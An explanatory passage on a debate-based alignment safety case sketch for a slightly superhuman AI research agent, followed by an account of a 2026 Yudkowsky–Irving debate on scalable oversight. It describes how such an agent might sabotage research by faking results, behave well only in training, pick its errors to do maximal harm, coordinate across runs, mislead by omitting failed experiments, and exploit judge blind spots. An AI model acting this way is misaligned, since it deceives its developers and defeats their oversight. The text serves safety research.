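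*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written at the UK AI Security Institute, describes what would have to be true, besides the rewards being accurate, before a developer could rely on a system trained through debate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch concerns a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results.

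The agent works in an offline datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a research question, runs for perhaps 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. In addition to a sound game, they would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the players close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, $\varepsilon'$.
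3. In deployment, its error rate does not rise above a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

A reward that has stopped rising is not enough to establish the first claim, because the players may have reached a local equilibrium, where small changes in strategy do not help but a very different strategy would. A model might also avoid trying the behaviour that training would reward, so developers need evidence that it has explored enough.

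The third claim is necessary because the agent faces new situations in deployment, and because it might behave well only during training. The proposed remedy is to keep training the agent during deployment. Debates assess every answer and action, and developers regularly update the agent with the resulting rewards.

For this to work, the agent must not be able to do much damage before the next update. Let $\rho$ be the greatest damage that one decision can do, $k$ the number of decisions between updates, and $T$ the total number of decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the sketch's limit on the total damage, divided by $T$, is

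$$\frac{\rho k}{\sqrt{T}} + \rho\,\varepsilon'$$

Further training shrinks the first term but not the second, which comes from errors that remain even at equilibrium, such as those that the judge rewards. Supporting the fourth claim therefore requires showing that the company can tolerate these errors.

An agent that takes 10,000 actions in a run with a 0.1% error rate makes about ten errors. The sketch cautiously assumes that the agent chooses its errors to do as much harm as possible. The argument holds if successful sabotage requires 50 bad actions, but fails if it requires only one. Each error must therefore be tolerable on its own, and the agent must not be able to accumulate them. Over 100 runs it would make about 1,000 errors, which is why the developers reset the datacentre after each run. Even then, copies of the same model might coordinate across runs without communicating.

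The developers would also train a separate checker and hold several debates about the finished paper, and use the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate caught 90% of false papers and their failures were independent, three debates would catch 99.9%. But if the paper contains the kind of error that the judge never recognises, it passes all three, because repetition only helps with errors that the judge misses by chance.

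An agent could mislead readers with a paper that contains no false statements, for example by reporting every successful experiment accurately and leaving out the failures. The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, and does not settle how far such honesty would lead to good conduct in research. Debating the agent's actions as well as its paper may catch some of these omissions, but small choices that each look innocent could still add up to a misleading result.

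In some settings, even one serious error is unacceptable. If an action destroys a company's only copy of its data, it is too late to learn from that action. The sketch suggests debating proposed actions before the agent carries them out, which would prevent some of the damage, but it does not claim that this would be enough.

An opponent directly helps only with the second claim, by making the rewards more accurate. A developer who used a judge without an opponent would also have to show that training had worked, that the agent would keep behaving well, and that its remaining errors were tolerable. According to the sketch, the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

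### Yudkowsky and Irving on what is achievable

People disagree about whether anyone can meet such conditions in time. gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records a 90-minute public debate on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that exceed their supervisors' abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer long known for his warnings about superhuman AI, debated Geoffrey Irving, by then chief scientist of Resolution, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026.

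Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of superhuman systems, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving strongly disagreed. Yudkowsky's point is hard to answer with a better protocol alone, because institutions have to carry it out. Under the safety case, for example, a company would have to keep resetting its datacentre, stop deploying an agent when the evidence was weak, and find the judge's blind spots before the agent exploited them.

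The strongest reply in Irving's own work is that developers may not have to solve the whole problem at once. The safety case sketch proposes using an early, slightly superhuman system for alignment research, in a setting where a few mistakes do little harm. That research could then help make more capable systems safe. Debate would have to achieve much less under this plan than if it had to provide a guarantee for every future system. But the plan works only if the early system's research is good enough to prepare for its successors, including in areas where human judges cannot assess its quality.
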